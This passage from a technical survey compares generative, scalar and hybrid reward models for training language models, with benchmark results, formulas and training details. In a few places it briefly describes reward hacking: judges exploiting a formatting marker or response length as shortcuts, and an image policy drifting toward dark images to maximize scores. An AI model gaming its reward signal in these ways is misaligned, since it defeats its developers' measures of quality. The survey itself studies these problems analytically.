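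The meta reward model is itself a scalar model, which slightly weakens the case for judges that only generate text. A scalar model that Liu and colleagues trained on compatible data from the same collection also beat DeepSeek-GRM on PPE Correctness, 66.7 to 59.8, but lost on RMB, 57.9 to 69.0. They suggest that DeepSeek-GRM wasn't good enough at reasoning to check difficult answers. Results from later systems support this explanation. On three of the five parts of PPE Correctness, *Reward Reasoning Model* reports 80.7 for its 32-billion-parameter judge, against 65.0 for DeepSeek-GRM with 32 votes and the meta reward model.

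RM-R1 classifies each prompt as chat or reasoning before judging it. For chat prompts, it writes a rubric, gives each criterion a weight, and justifies the weights. For reasoning prompts, where correctness matters most, it relies on its own solution instead of a rubric.

In one example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Response A lists eleven symptoms without explanation, and response B lists seven and explains each one. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone gave relevance the most weight, left accuracy out of its rubric and chose A. RM-R1 gave accuracy 40 percent of the weight and chose B, partly on the grounds that vision loss isn't typical of the disease. That objection is doubtful, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina. But because B was the labeled answer, outcome-only training would have rewarded this rationale in full.

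The best RM-R1 model averaged 81.5 over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The best scalar model in the comparison, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, averaged 78.8, and GPT-4o averaged 77.7. RM-R1's whole lead over the scalar model came from RM-Bench, where it scored 83.9 to 70.9. The scalar model did better on RewardBench (95.1 to 90.9) and slightly better on RMB. RM-R1's largest gains were in mathematics and code, where the ability to solve the problem should help most.

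### Labels that are correct by construction

A judge trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any regularity in the labels. Chen and colleagues found that in about 30 percent of the pairs in a popular preference collection, only the rejected response contained a certain formatting marker. A judge could have earned full reward on those pairs by looking for the marker, so the researchers removed them.

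Whitehouse and colleagues used no human labels. For 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, they asked a language model to alter the user's instruction slightly and then answer the altered version. They labeled that answer the worse one because it responds to the wrong request, though it may be well written. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response was one with a wrong final answer. The judge's verdict can therefore be checked even for open-ended chat. But the judge is trained on one kind of failure, and two real attempts at the same request may differ in much subtler ways.

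RRM's 420,000 pairs have several kinds of label. Of these pairs, 180,000 came from questions with known answers, where a program could find one correct and one incorrect response. GPT-4o labeled another 80,000.

### Rewarding consistency between orders

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on both orders of every response pair, in the same batch, so that its verdicts would flip less often when the responses swap places. They then tried a stricter *position-consistency reward*, which gives 1 only if the judge chooses the better response in both orders.

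J1 also has a pointwise version, which sees one response at a time and so can't be biased by the order of the responses. No one had labeled individual responses with scores, so its training reward comes from pairs. The judge scores the two responses in a pair separately, from 0 to 10, and earns a reward of 1 if the better response gets the higher score. Its weakness is that it can give both responses the same score.

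The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter judges on PPE Correctness. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of correct verdicts among pairs with no flip or tie.

| Judge | Correct in the first order | Flips or ties | Correct in both orders | Correct when firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, before training | 54.7% | 44.1% | 30.2% | 54% |
| Pairwise, trained on both orders | 59.2% | 36.8% | 39.1% | 62% |
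| Pairwise, consistency reward | 58.4% | 28.7% | 43.9% | 62% |
| Pointwise | – | 9.4% | 53.8% | 59% |

The consistency reward reduced flips, so the judge was firm on more pairs, but its accuracy in a single order stayed about the same. Whitehouse and colleagues correctly conclude that the pointwise judge does better under the strict measure, but that measure favors it, since random guessing scores close to 50 percent pointwise and only 25 percent pairwise. On firm verdicts, the pairwise judges were at least as accurate as the pointwise ones. This was also true at 70 billion parameters, where the pairwise judge was right 78 percent of the time and the pointwise judge 75 percent.

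The larger pairwise J1 scored 93.3 on RewardBench, 82.7 on RM-Bench and 60.0 on JudgeBench. It averaged 69.6 over both halves of PPE, which also tests agreement with human preferences, compared with 62.2 for DeepSeek-GRM. Whitehouse and colleagues attribute this lead to their training method and synthetic data. But the Llama model they started from already scored 65.8 as a prompted judge, so about half of the lead was there before training.

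### From pairwise verdicts to rewards

RRM compares two responses at a time, so choosing among more requires a tournament. In a knockout, responses are paired at random and the winners advance. Picking one of 32 responses this way takes 31 comparisons in five rounds. Comparing every response with every other takes 496, and the results are used to give each response an Elo rating, as in chess. On the MATH benchmark, with eight candidates per problem, the 32-billion-parameter RRM chose a correct answer for 90.0 percent of problems by knockout and only slightly more, 90.3 percent, by Elo, which took four times as many comparisons.

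In knockout tournaments among 32 candidate answers on three sets of academic questions, the same judge picked a correct answer 77.4 percent of the time, compared with 56.0 percent for GPT-4o and 55.8 percent for a 27-billion-parameter scalar model.

Reinforcement learning for a policy needs a reward for every response, not only the winner. RRM's developers sampled eight responses to each prompt, matched each against four random opponents and used the Elo ratings as rewards. Hong and colleagues found a more direct method for Think-RM, based on the fact that GRPO needs only the differences between rewards. A response's reward minus the group average is the same as its average lead over the whole group:

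$$r_i - \bar{r} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_i - r_j)$$

The judge's verdict on a pair can replace $r_i - r_j$, so no response needs its own score. One version of Think-RM gives verdicts from −3 to 3, where the size shows how strong the preference is. Suppose response A beats B by 2 and C by 3, and B beats C by 1. The totals are 5 for A, −1 for B and −4 for C. Dividing by three, the number of responses, gives +1.67, −0.33 and −1.33. Dividing these by their standard deviation gives the advantages +1.09, −0.22 and −0.87.

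Another version of Think-RM outputs only which response is better. Hong and colleagues then divide the verdict by the length of the rationale, assuming that a judge reasons longer when the responses are close in quality. That seems plausible on average, but a rationale can also be long because the problem is long.

### What imitation adds and what reinforcement learning adds

Most of these systems combine imitation with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their headline scores how much each contributed. Liu and colleagues separated the two most clearly. Their judge averaged 66.1 after general instruction training only. Imitating filtered rationales raised this to 68.8, reinforcement learning without those rationales raised it to 68.7, and doing both raised it to 69.9. Either method alone produced about 70 percent of the combined gain, so the two seem to teach many of the same things.

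Reinforcement learning also made voting more useful. With a single sampled critique, the judge scored about the same before and after reinforcement learning (67.8 and 67.9), but with eight votes its score rose from 69.3 to 70.6. If this isn't chance, the training made the judge's errors less alike from sample to sample, so they canceled out more often.

Chen and colleagues compared ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter model:

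| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, all data | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Imitating 8,700 rationales | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

On RewardBench, a model trained to name the better response without reasoning did almost as well as the full RM-R1. Most of the improvement on RMB came from imitation, while most of the improvement on RM-Bench came from reinforcement learning.

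Chen and colleagues also say that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but it seems to account for most of the improvement, at least on RewardBench. The untrained model scored 85.8, and reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 89.5. Adding instructions to write rubrics raised it to 90.1, then sorting prompts into chat and reasoning raised it to 90.8, and training by imitation beforehand raised it to 91.4. The better argument for imitation is that it makes training more stable. When a smaller model was trained without it, the rationales grew steadily longer and the reward dropped sharply near the end, whereas with imitation first the reward rose smoothly.

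A mathematical argument also supports training beyond imitation. Suppose a judge can follow either sound criteria or a shortcut, such as choosing the longer response. The two usually agree. When they disagree, the shortcut tends to produce a wrong verdict, so a filter that keeps only correct rationales will remove many of those cases. If the two disagree in one of every 10,000 rationales that survive the filter, a set of 8,700 has a 42 percent chance of containing no such case ($0.9999^{8700} \approx 0.42$), in which case the judge can't learn from it that the shortcut is wrong. Reinforcement learning uses the judge's own unfiltered attempts. If the two disagree in one of every 1,000 attempts, a judge that makes seven attempts at each of 64,000 pairs would meet about 450 such cases.

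The rates here are invented, and the argument shows only that reinforcement learning can expose a shortcut, not that it will. RM-R1's own imitation data also don't fit the argument perfectly. About a quarter of Claude's rationales reached the wrong verdict, but Chen and colleagues kept these hard cases and had o3 write corrected rationales after showing it the right answer. Liu and colleagues found that rationales written this way sometimes skipped the critique and went straight to the verdict, especially on reasoning tasks.

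J1 generates new rationales throughout training. An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, used the same synthetic pairs and the same Llama models but learned by direct preference optimization (DPO) from stored examples of better and worse rationales. On PPE, J1 scored 59.8 to EvalPlanner's 54.1 at 8 billion parameters, and 69.6 to 67.9 at 70 billion. On RewardBench, the larger EvalPlanner was half a point ahead. Generating new rationales during training therefore seems to help, and to help the smaller model more.

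### Does longer reasoning help?

Earlier generative judges usually wrote a few hundred tokens. Hong and colleagues argue that sampling many such short rationales doesn't solve hard cases, because none is thorough enough to find one false statement in a fluent answer. They had a reasoning model write several rationales for each pair of answers and kept the longest one with the correct verdict. They trained Think-RM on these rationales to write thousands of tokens, check its conclusions and try a second approach. Reinforcement learning then reduced the repetition it had picked up. On RM-Bench, Think-RM scored 8 percent higher than both a scalar model and a judge that voted over short rationales.

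Two other teams directly varied how long their judges could reason. Chen and colleagues trained separate 14-billion-parameter judges with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and average accuracy improved as the limit rose. RRM's accuracy on RewardBench also rose with longer limits at all three model sizes, but its developers cut off its thinking at the limit, so part of their result may show only that interrupting reasoning lowers accuracy. Chen and colleagues' evidence is stronger because each of their judges had a chance to learn to be brief.

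But J1's pairwise rationales settled at only around 500 tokens during training, and its 70-billion-parameter version still came within about a point of the best RM-R1 model on RM-Bench. J1 is larger than that RM-R1 model, so this doesn't prove that length is unimportant, but a high score clearly doesn't require thousands of tokens. In DeepSeek-GRM, reinforcement learning lengthened the rationales mostly for reasoning prompts. They barely grew for chat and became slightly shorter for safety.

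Liu and colleagues doubt that long reasoning improves a general-purpose judge much. They tested R1 on 300 RewardBench questions, and it scored 84.9 overall, below their own 27-billion-parameter judge. On the reasoning questions, it scored 95.6 percent. Whitehouse and colleagues report an overall score of 90.6 for R1 on the same benchmark. The smaller sample in Liu and colleagues' test could account for a couple of points of the gap between the overall scores, and differences in prompting may explain some of the rest.

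The RRM paper also reports a control, DirectJudge, trained on the same data and starting models but without reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter RRM led it by only 91.2 to 90.4 on RewardBench. RRM was far ahead on reasoning questions (98.3 to 90.9) but behind on difficult chat (81.1 to 85.1). The JudgeLRM and Mix-GRM papers also study this difference between tasks.

### Fewer labels and better rationales

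All five systems need labeled pairs, and several later projects try to reduce that need. *GRAM-R²* (2025) uses unlabeled data to teach a reward model to write rationales along with its preferences. The model is meant to be general enough for developers to adapt to new tasks with little or no further training, and it outperformed strong scalar and generative baselines.

*ConsistRM* (2026) trains a judge without human feedback, using the consistency of the judge's own outputs, including how closely its critiques agree in meaning. This improved Qwen3-14B by 1.3 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 1.6. The gains are small, but they required no labels. However, a judge can be consistently wrong. If it wrongly prefers the longer response in seven of eight attempts, training on agreement will strengthen that preference, whereas a correct label would weaken it.

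*ReasonGRM* (2025) scores generated rationales with a measure called R* and uses the scores to choose which ones to train on. In its ablations, the quality of the rationales and each stage of training contributed to the final result. Think-RM used a simple rule, keeping the longest correct rationale, but length is a crude sign of quality.

*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) changes the training objective instead. The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula assumes that each response has one fixed score. When a judge reasons first, its scores depend on the rationale $v$ that it happened to write, so the probability of preferring $y^+$ to $y^-$ is an average over possible rationales:

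$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \mathbb{E}_v\big[\text{sigmoid}(r_v(y^+) - r_v(y^-))\big]$$

Suppose the judge is equally likely to write either of two rationales. One gives the better response a 0.9 chance of being preferred, and the other gives it 0.1. The average probability is 0.5, so the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Computing the loss for each rationale separately and then averaging would give 1.20. That is a different objective, and it penalizes the bad rationale much more heavily.

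Training on the averaged probability credits each rationale in proportion to the probability it gave the right answer, here 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. Outcome-only training bases the reward only on whether the verdict is correct, so a rationale that left the judge 51 percent sure of the better response would earn the same reward as one that left it 99 percent sure.

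## The case for keeping a direct numerical score

A scalar reward model already distinguishes a 51 percent preference from a 99 percent one. When the model ranks a pair correctly, Bradley-Terry training adjusts the scores more if the preference is weak than if it is strong.

A scalar model is also fast. In *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter scalar model took 0.015 seconds per example on two H100 graphics processors, while an RM-R1 judge of the same size took 5.1 seconds. All the scores lie on one scale, so a scalar model can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the order of the responses can't affect it. A pairwise judge can fail in both ways. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on judging generated images, reports an inconsistency rate of 54.7 percent for Qwen3.5-9B when the two candidates swapped places.

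None of this helps if the scores are wrong, and scalar models have often failed on unfamiliar data. Their defenders blame the training data.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI noticed that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. Higher scores on RewardBench didn't reliably lead to higher scores on newer benchmarks. The team kept the Bradley-Terry method and worked on the data instead. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs, nearly all containing text written by language models, and kept 26 million of them.

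The first stage had eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. Human annotators labeled some, using search engines and language models to check facts and code, but made the final decisions themselves. Language models labeled the rest. After each round, the team tested a reward model on the human-labeled pairs and looked for new pairs similar to those it judged poorly. If the model gave the correct response a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, the system fetched eight similar pairs. Otherwise it fetched $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is four pairs at $p = 0.6$ and one at $p = 0.95$. Language models then labeled the new pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples. Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months at 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 100,000 labels in total.

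The second stage used no human labor. The team trained another reward model only on the human-verified pairs and kept a public pair only if its label agreed with this model and with either the first-stage model or the language-model judges. In a sample check, people agreed with 86 percent of the labels that the filter kept and 92 percent of those it reversed.

The table compares two of the resulting scalar models with the generative judges from the previous section, using figures that Liu and colleagues collected.

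| Model | Parameters | RewardBench | RMB | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama | 8B | 96.4 | 86.4 | 92.8 | 83.4 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 8B | 93.7 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 75.1 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with meta reward model | 27B | 90.4 | 70.3 | – | 63.2 | – |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled | 32B | 90.9 | 69.8 | 83.9 | – | – |
| J1 | 70B | 93.3 | – | 82.7 | 72.9 | 60.0 |

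The Llama version wins every comparison, usually by a wide margin. The JudgeBench gap is inflated because J1 has to be right in both response orders and a scalar model doesn't. The Qwen3 version was trained on the same data but is much weaker, so good data can't fully explain the Llama version's results.

More importantly, none of these generative judges had Skywork's data, so the table can't show that scalar scoring is the better method. *RRC* compared the two methods using the same 40,500 human-labeled pairs and the same 3-billion-parameter base model, and the generative judge was clearly better at ranking responses. But it had an advantage because it also learned from the annotators' written explanations.

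The evidence that curation works is stronger. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the small starting set brought no improvement, whereas 290,000 curated pairs enabled an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. After eight rounds, the filtered data produced an average score of 79.0 with human guidance and 74.2 without it.

Some of the labelers were reasoning models with web search, so the scalar model learned partly from judgments made after reasoning. When Liu and colleagues combined all of their labeling models into one judge, it averaged 86.0 over the seven benchmarks, against 85.8 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This is perhaps the best argument for scalar models, because developers run the reasoning only when they label the data, not for every response they score.

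However, the averages obscure differences between tasks. The combined judge led by 6 points on PPE Correctness and 8 on JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out the right answer. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model prompted as a judge at its high-effort setting, also beat the Llama model on JudgeBench, 86.2 to 80.0. o3-mini led by 14 points on reasoning and 21 on coding, but trailed by 9 on knowledge. A single pass seems to be enough for recalling facts, but often not for tracing a program.

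Skywork-Reward-V2 also worked as a training reward. Reinforcement learning with the Llama version raised a Llama policy's average on four chat benchmarks from 33.2 to 40.9, while an older 27-billion-parameter scalar model raised it only to 34.4. The experiment didn't include a reasoning judge.

### Have later models overtaken it?

On the published figures, generative reward models barely outperform scalar ones, which output a score directly. *Skill-RM* (2026) gives a prompted Qwen3.5-27B a library of criteria and checking tools, and reports an average of 86.2 on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, against 85.6 for the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model. Skill-RM's average rises to 89.1 with extra material for each question, such as reference answers, but the scalar model was not given this material. The comparison also omits an experimental Skywork model, additionally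 trained on the pairs with reversed labels, which averages 88.6 on the same benchmarks.

Jiao and colleagues described their branch-and-rethink judge as state of the art, with scores of 92.1 on RewardBench, 85.9 on RM-Bench and 74.7 on RMB. Their main table leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, whose Llama version has higher reported scores on all three benchmarks. In a more closely matched comparison, the hybrid model from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* averaged 84.3, while the Skywork model built on the same Qwen3-8B averaged 83.2.

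The advantage of scalar models may depend on model size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found them ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but generative judges improved substantially from 7 to 32 billion. Liu and colleagues kept the Skywork-Reward-V2 series to 8 billion parameters or fewer, partly because of training costs. The Qwen3.5-27B model in *Skill-RM* averaged 83.9 with an ordinary prompt and no library, so the best general models of late 2026 are probably better judges than Skywork-Reward-V2.

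### What a written score loses

A judge that outputs only "8" discards any information it had about whether the response was a strong 8 or a weak one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had judges score responses from 1 to 9 without reasoning first. GPT-4o gave both responses the same score in 17 percent of RewardBench pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35 percent. On a scale of 1 to 99, GPT-4o still tied in 20 percent of pairs and Llama in 24 percent, perhaps because models tend to output a few round numbers.

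Ties are especially harmful in GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group of responses (*rollouts*) to the same prompt. Suppose a policy writes four responses, from best to worst:

| Response | Scalar score | Advantage | Written score | Advantage | Written score, one lower | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | +1.23 | 8 | 0 | 8 | +0.58 |
| B | 1.8 | +0.31 | 8 | 0 | 8 | +0.58 |
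| C | 1.7 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | +0.58 |
| D | 1.2 | −1.54 | 8 | 0 | 7 | −1.73 |

When every response in a group gets an 8, the policy learns nothing from the group. If one response gets a 7 instead, the policy learns to avoid it, but it learns to imitate the rest equally, even if some are better than others.

Sampling adds noise to a judge's scores. The same response may get an 8 on one run and a 7 on the next, and GRPO treats the lower score the same way whether it comes from noise or from a worse response.

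A generative judge is also harder to train. If a scalar model gives the preferred response a 60 percent chance of being preferred, the gradient of the loss pushes that response's score up with a strength of 0.4 and the other's down by the same amount. A written "7" provides no such gradient, because the judge samples it as a token and a program then reads it. Ordinary next-token training doesn't replace that gradient, since it treats "8" and "2" as equally wrong when the label is "7".

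Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem, but the choice of reward matters. When Jiao and colleagues rewarded their judge for writing a preference strength close to the annotated one, on a scale from −3 to 3, it became less accurate than with a simple right-or-wrong reward. They suggest that it learned to match numbers instead of picking winners. Some of those numbers were also arbitrary, because most of the datasets lacked preference strengths and the team assigned 2 to every winner. *IRPM* (2026) stays closer to Bradley-Terry. Its judge writes several critiques and scores for each response in a pair, and each score receives a reward based on how it compares with the other response's scores. If the preferred response gets 8 and 6 and the other gets 7 and 5, the 8 beats both of the other response's scores, while the 6 beats only the 5.

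The precision of scalar models has another drawback. If the four scores above were 1.702, 1.701, 1.700 and 1.697, GRPO would still assign advantages from +1.07 to −1.60, even though the differences might mean nothing. The Ties test in RewardBench 2 checks for this problem with questions that have many equally good answers. The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 34.0 on it and the 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored 81.2, while LMUnit, a generative judge that uses rubrics, scored 90.6.

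### Averaging over the possible scores

Defenders of generative judges reply that the lost information is still in the model. Before it writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score token, and a program can take the average:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{s=1}^{K} s \cdot p(s \mid x, y)$$

Suppose a judge assigns scores of 7, 8 and 9 probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for one response, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for another. It would most likely write "8" for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 7.8 and 8.2.

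Wang and colleagues found this average more accurate than the single most likely score or verdict in 92 of 120 cases. When models scored responses separately and without reasoning, using the average raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0 to 88.0 percent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2 to 79.3 percent. When GPT-4o gave both responses in a pair the same written score, the right response had the higher average 72 percent of the time.

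Reasoning before scoring made the method less useful. When Llama wrote a short explanation first, the method raised its accuracy only from 69.6 to 72.7. The explanation had mostly determined the score before the judge gave it. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.103 to 0.039. These were older chat models writing brief explanations, but *RRC* reports the same problem in a judge trained to reason. After its rationale, 88 percent of its verdict probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Averaging over several rationales, as in *Generative Verifiers*, restores some of the spread but takes more compute.

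### Win rates within a group

Another way to get a number is to let the judge do what it does best, which is compare. Each of $G$ responses to a prompt meets all the others, and its reward is the share of comparisons it wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[y_i \text{ beats } y_j]$$

If the judge ranks the four tied responses correctly, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and GRPO gives them advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. This breaks the tie, but any four responses in a strict order get these same advantages, whether A is barely or far better than B.

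*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses this reward as a baseline for training models to write long answers. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) tested the conversion in image generation by turning an existing model's scores into win rates without changing the model. This substantially reduced the policy's drift toward dark images, so at least some of the reward hacking there came from maximizing raw scores, not from the scorer alone.

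When each response is rewarded by its win rate against the others in its group, the average reward is always one half, however good the responses are, because every win is another response's loss. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that GRPO still updates the policy on this reward, although no policy can raise its average. The policy learns to produce responses that beat its other responses, and the reward curve can't show whether the policy is improving.

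### Rankings as rewards

*RRC* (August 2026) makes the fullest case for comparisons. Its *self-competitive ranking* gives each response a reward of 0.1 for every win within its group. GRPO's normalization removes constant factors like this 0.1, so the reward is equivalent to the win rate. *RRC* also adds a way to handle contradictory comparisons. Suppose that in eight votes per pair, A beats B by 7 to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The order A, B, C contradicts 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 votes, fewer than any other order, so the method tries to find that one. In the 8-billion-parameter experiment, leaving out this step lowered the score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval2 by 1.9 points.

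The alternative, *anchor-guided ranking*, compares each response with $n$ fixed responses $a_1, \dots, a_n$ written in advance by a reference policy:

$$r_i = 0.1 \times \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i \text{ beats } a_k]$$

The average reward can rise as the policy improves because the anchors don't change. The table shows results for a Llama-3.1-8B policy that reasons before answering, with reward models of the same size. The two chat columns give win rates against GPT-4's answers.

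| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 |
| Probability of the verdict token | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 |
| Wins against 8 anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 |
| Wins against 8 anchors, 8 votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 |

The same kind of judge produced a better policy when its comparisons were counted as wins instead of probabilities. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy scored 36.4 on AlpacaEval2 when the reward was wins within the group and 30.1 when it was averaged probabilities. Both methods used the same number of judge queries, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference.

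*RRC* presents anchors as a way to save queries, but they do so only when the group is large enough or the anchors are few enough. A full tournament, which compares every pair among $m$ responses, takes $m(m-1)/2$ queries. That grows as $m^2$, not as $m \log m$ as the paper states. With eight responses and eight anchors, as in the table, anchors need 64 queries and the full tournament needs 28. Anchors could also bring back the original problem of ties, because a policy's responses tie again once they all beat all eight anchors.

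The scalar model in this experiment learned from 40,500 preference pairs, compared with 26 million for Skywork-Reward-V2. The results therefore show that a generative judge can supply a better reward than a scalar model trained on the same preference labels, but they don't show that it would beat Skywork-Reward-V2.

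## The case for computing the score from a written critique

Supporters of hybrid reward models think text is good for analysis but poor for scoring, so they use a numerical output layer, or *head*, to compute the score from the critique. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek call such models "semi-scalar".

### Critiques from an outside model

An early version kept the critic and the scorer apart. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, prompted six chat models to write a short critique of each response. They appended the critique to the response and trained a scalar model on the combined text with the loss

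$$-\log \text{sigmoid}\big(r(x, y^+ : c^+) - r(x, y^- : c^-) - m\big)$$

Here $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the critiques of the preferred and rejected responses. The margin $m$ is larger when annotators thought one response was much better, which pushes the two responses' scores further apart. The same chat model must also critique every new response before the scorer can score it.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions after training on 5,000 human-labeled pairs. The columns are the models the team built the scorer from.

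| Critic | Llama 2, 7B base | Command, 35B base | Command R, 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 71.8 | 90.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 43.1 | 73.9 | 74.5 |
| Command R+ | 69.9 | 81.4 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.0 | 85.3 | 87.1 |

Good critiques helped both base models a lot, while a weak critic made the smaller one worse. Command R, which had already trained on a large amount of preference data, did best on these questions without critiques. On difficult chat questions, though, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised Command R's accuracy from 73.9 to 82.5.

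Ye and colleagues estimate that a pair with high-quality critiques is worth about 40 ordinary pairs. That figure applies to their best critic, GPT-4 Turbo. A scorer trained on 5,000 pairs with its critiques beat one trained on 200,000 pairs without any. With Command R+ as the critic, 5,000 pairs were worth about 90,000, or 18 ordinary pairs each. Scorers trained on only 5,000 pairs also had a lot of room to improve, as all but one did worse than chance on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions. At 200,000 pairs, Command R+'s critiques made little difference to the overall score. The estimate also leaves out a running cost, because developers pay for a label once but need a new critique for every response they score.

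Ye and colleagues tested whether the scorer merely copies the critic's opinion by asking Command R+ to score the responses itself, from 0 to 10. It ranked 6.7 percent of the reasoning pairs correctly, or 36.9 percent if it wrote a critique first. The 35-billion-parameter base model reached 81.4 percent by reading Command R+'s critiques. Random guessing would get 50 percent, so most of Command R+'s failures were probably ties, which counted as wrong. This is good evidence for the hybrid view, because the critiques evidently helped the scorer separate responses that the critic's own written scores did not.

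### Critique-out-Loud

Later in 2024, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, built a model that needs no outside critic once it is trained. Their model, CLoud, has two heads on one network. The language-modeling head writes the critique, and the reward head computes a score after reading it. Training has three steps:

1. Llama-3.1-405B writes critiques of the training responses, and the smaller model learns to imitate them.
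2. The smaller model writes its own critiques of the same responses, which replace the originals.
3. Both heads train on the new critiques with a joint loss.

The joint loss is

$$L = L_{\text{RM}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{SFT}}$$

where $L_{\text{RM}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on scores computed after reading the critiques, and $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the next-token loss on the critiques themselves. The second term keeps the model from forgetting how to write critiques while it learns to score. The best $\lambda$ was 5/4 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3/4 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

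The second step matters because the only critiques CLoud has in use are its own. A reward head trained on the larger model's critiques would learn to rely on better analysis than CLoud produces. Skipping the step lowered average accuracy on RewardBench by 5.6 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.0 points at 70 billion. CLoud's lead over a scalar model with the same base and training pairs was 4.7 points at the smaller size and 5.8 at the larger, so skipping the step would have erased the lead at 8 billion parameters.

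The benefit was smaller in best-of-N selection. When each model chose among 16 responses to each prompt in ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, CLoud's choices had a win rate 1.8 points higher than the scalar model's at 8 billion parameters and 0.9 points higher at 70 billion. Llama-3.1-405B labeled the training pairs, wrote the example critiques and judged the ArenaHard responses. CLoud was therefore trained on the judge's critiques as well as its preferences, while the scalar model was trained only on the preferences.

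CLoud can also average its scores over several sampled critiques. With up to 16 critiques, accuracy on reasoning questions rose by at most 0.7 points, and the gains were consistent only for responses of one or two sentences. Averaging made no difference in best-of-N selection.

An example from the paper shows that the score can disagree with the critique. The question asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The answer is −2, but one response says −1. The 70-billion-parameter CLoud wrote that −1 "is correct", yet scored that response 0.0046 and the right one 0.0193. The ranking is right, but the gap is so small that the Bradley-Terry formula gives the right response only a 50.4 percent chance of being preferred. The score can differ from the critique because the reward head takes both the response and the critique as input.

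Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results when they trained a 27-billion-parameter CLoud model to compare with DeepSeek-GRM. It averaged 68.7 over four test sets, while their scalar model averaged 68.6. CLoud scored higher on RMB (63.4 to 57.9) but lower on PPE Correctness (62.4 to 66.7). Training a judge to imitate critiques may not help much if it can't work out the answer itself.

### Critiques the model writes and filters itself

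CLoud still needs a stronger model to write its first critiques, and developers whose own model is already the strongest available don't have one. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had the model write its own critiques. In their system, Critic-RM, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote ten critiques of each response and gave a score from 1 to 10 with every critique. The team kept a pair of responses only if the preferred one had the higher average score. The model then either summarized the ten critiques or rated them and kept the best two.

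Writing critiques improves with repeated training on varied examples, but a reward head tends to overfit if it sees the same pairs more than once. Yu and colleagues therefore changed the balance between the two losses during training:

$$L = \lambda(t)\, \ell_{\text{critique}} + (1 - \lambda(t))\, \ell_{\text{reward}}$$

In the first of two passes through the data, $\lambda$ is 1 and the model learns only to write critiques. In the second, $\lambda$ falls steadily from 1 to 0.1. Keeping $\lambda$ constant or training the reward head first gave worse results.

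The table compares models that Yu and colleagues trained on the same preference pairs and the same Llama model.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Averaging over 32 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 86.4 | – |
| Outside critiques, as in Ye and colleagues | 87.3 | – |
| CLoud | 87.6 | 88.5 |
| Critic-RM, summarized critiques | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| Critic-RM, best-rated critiques | 90.5 | 91.0 |

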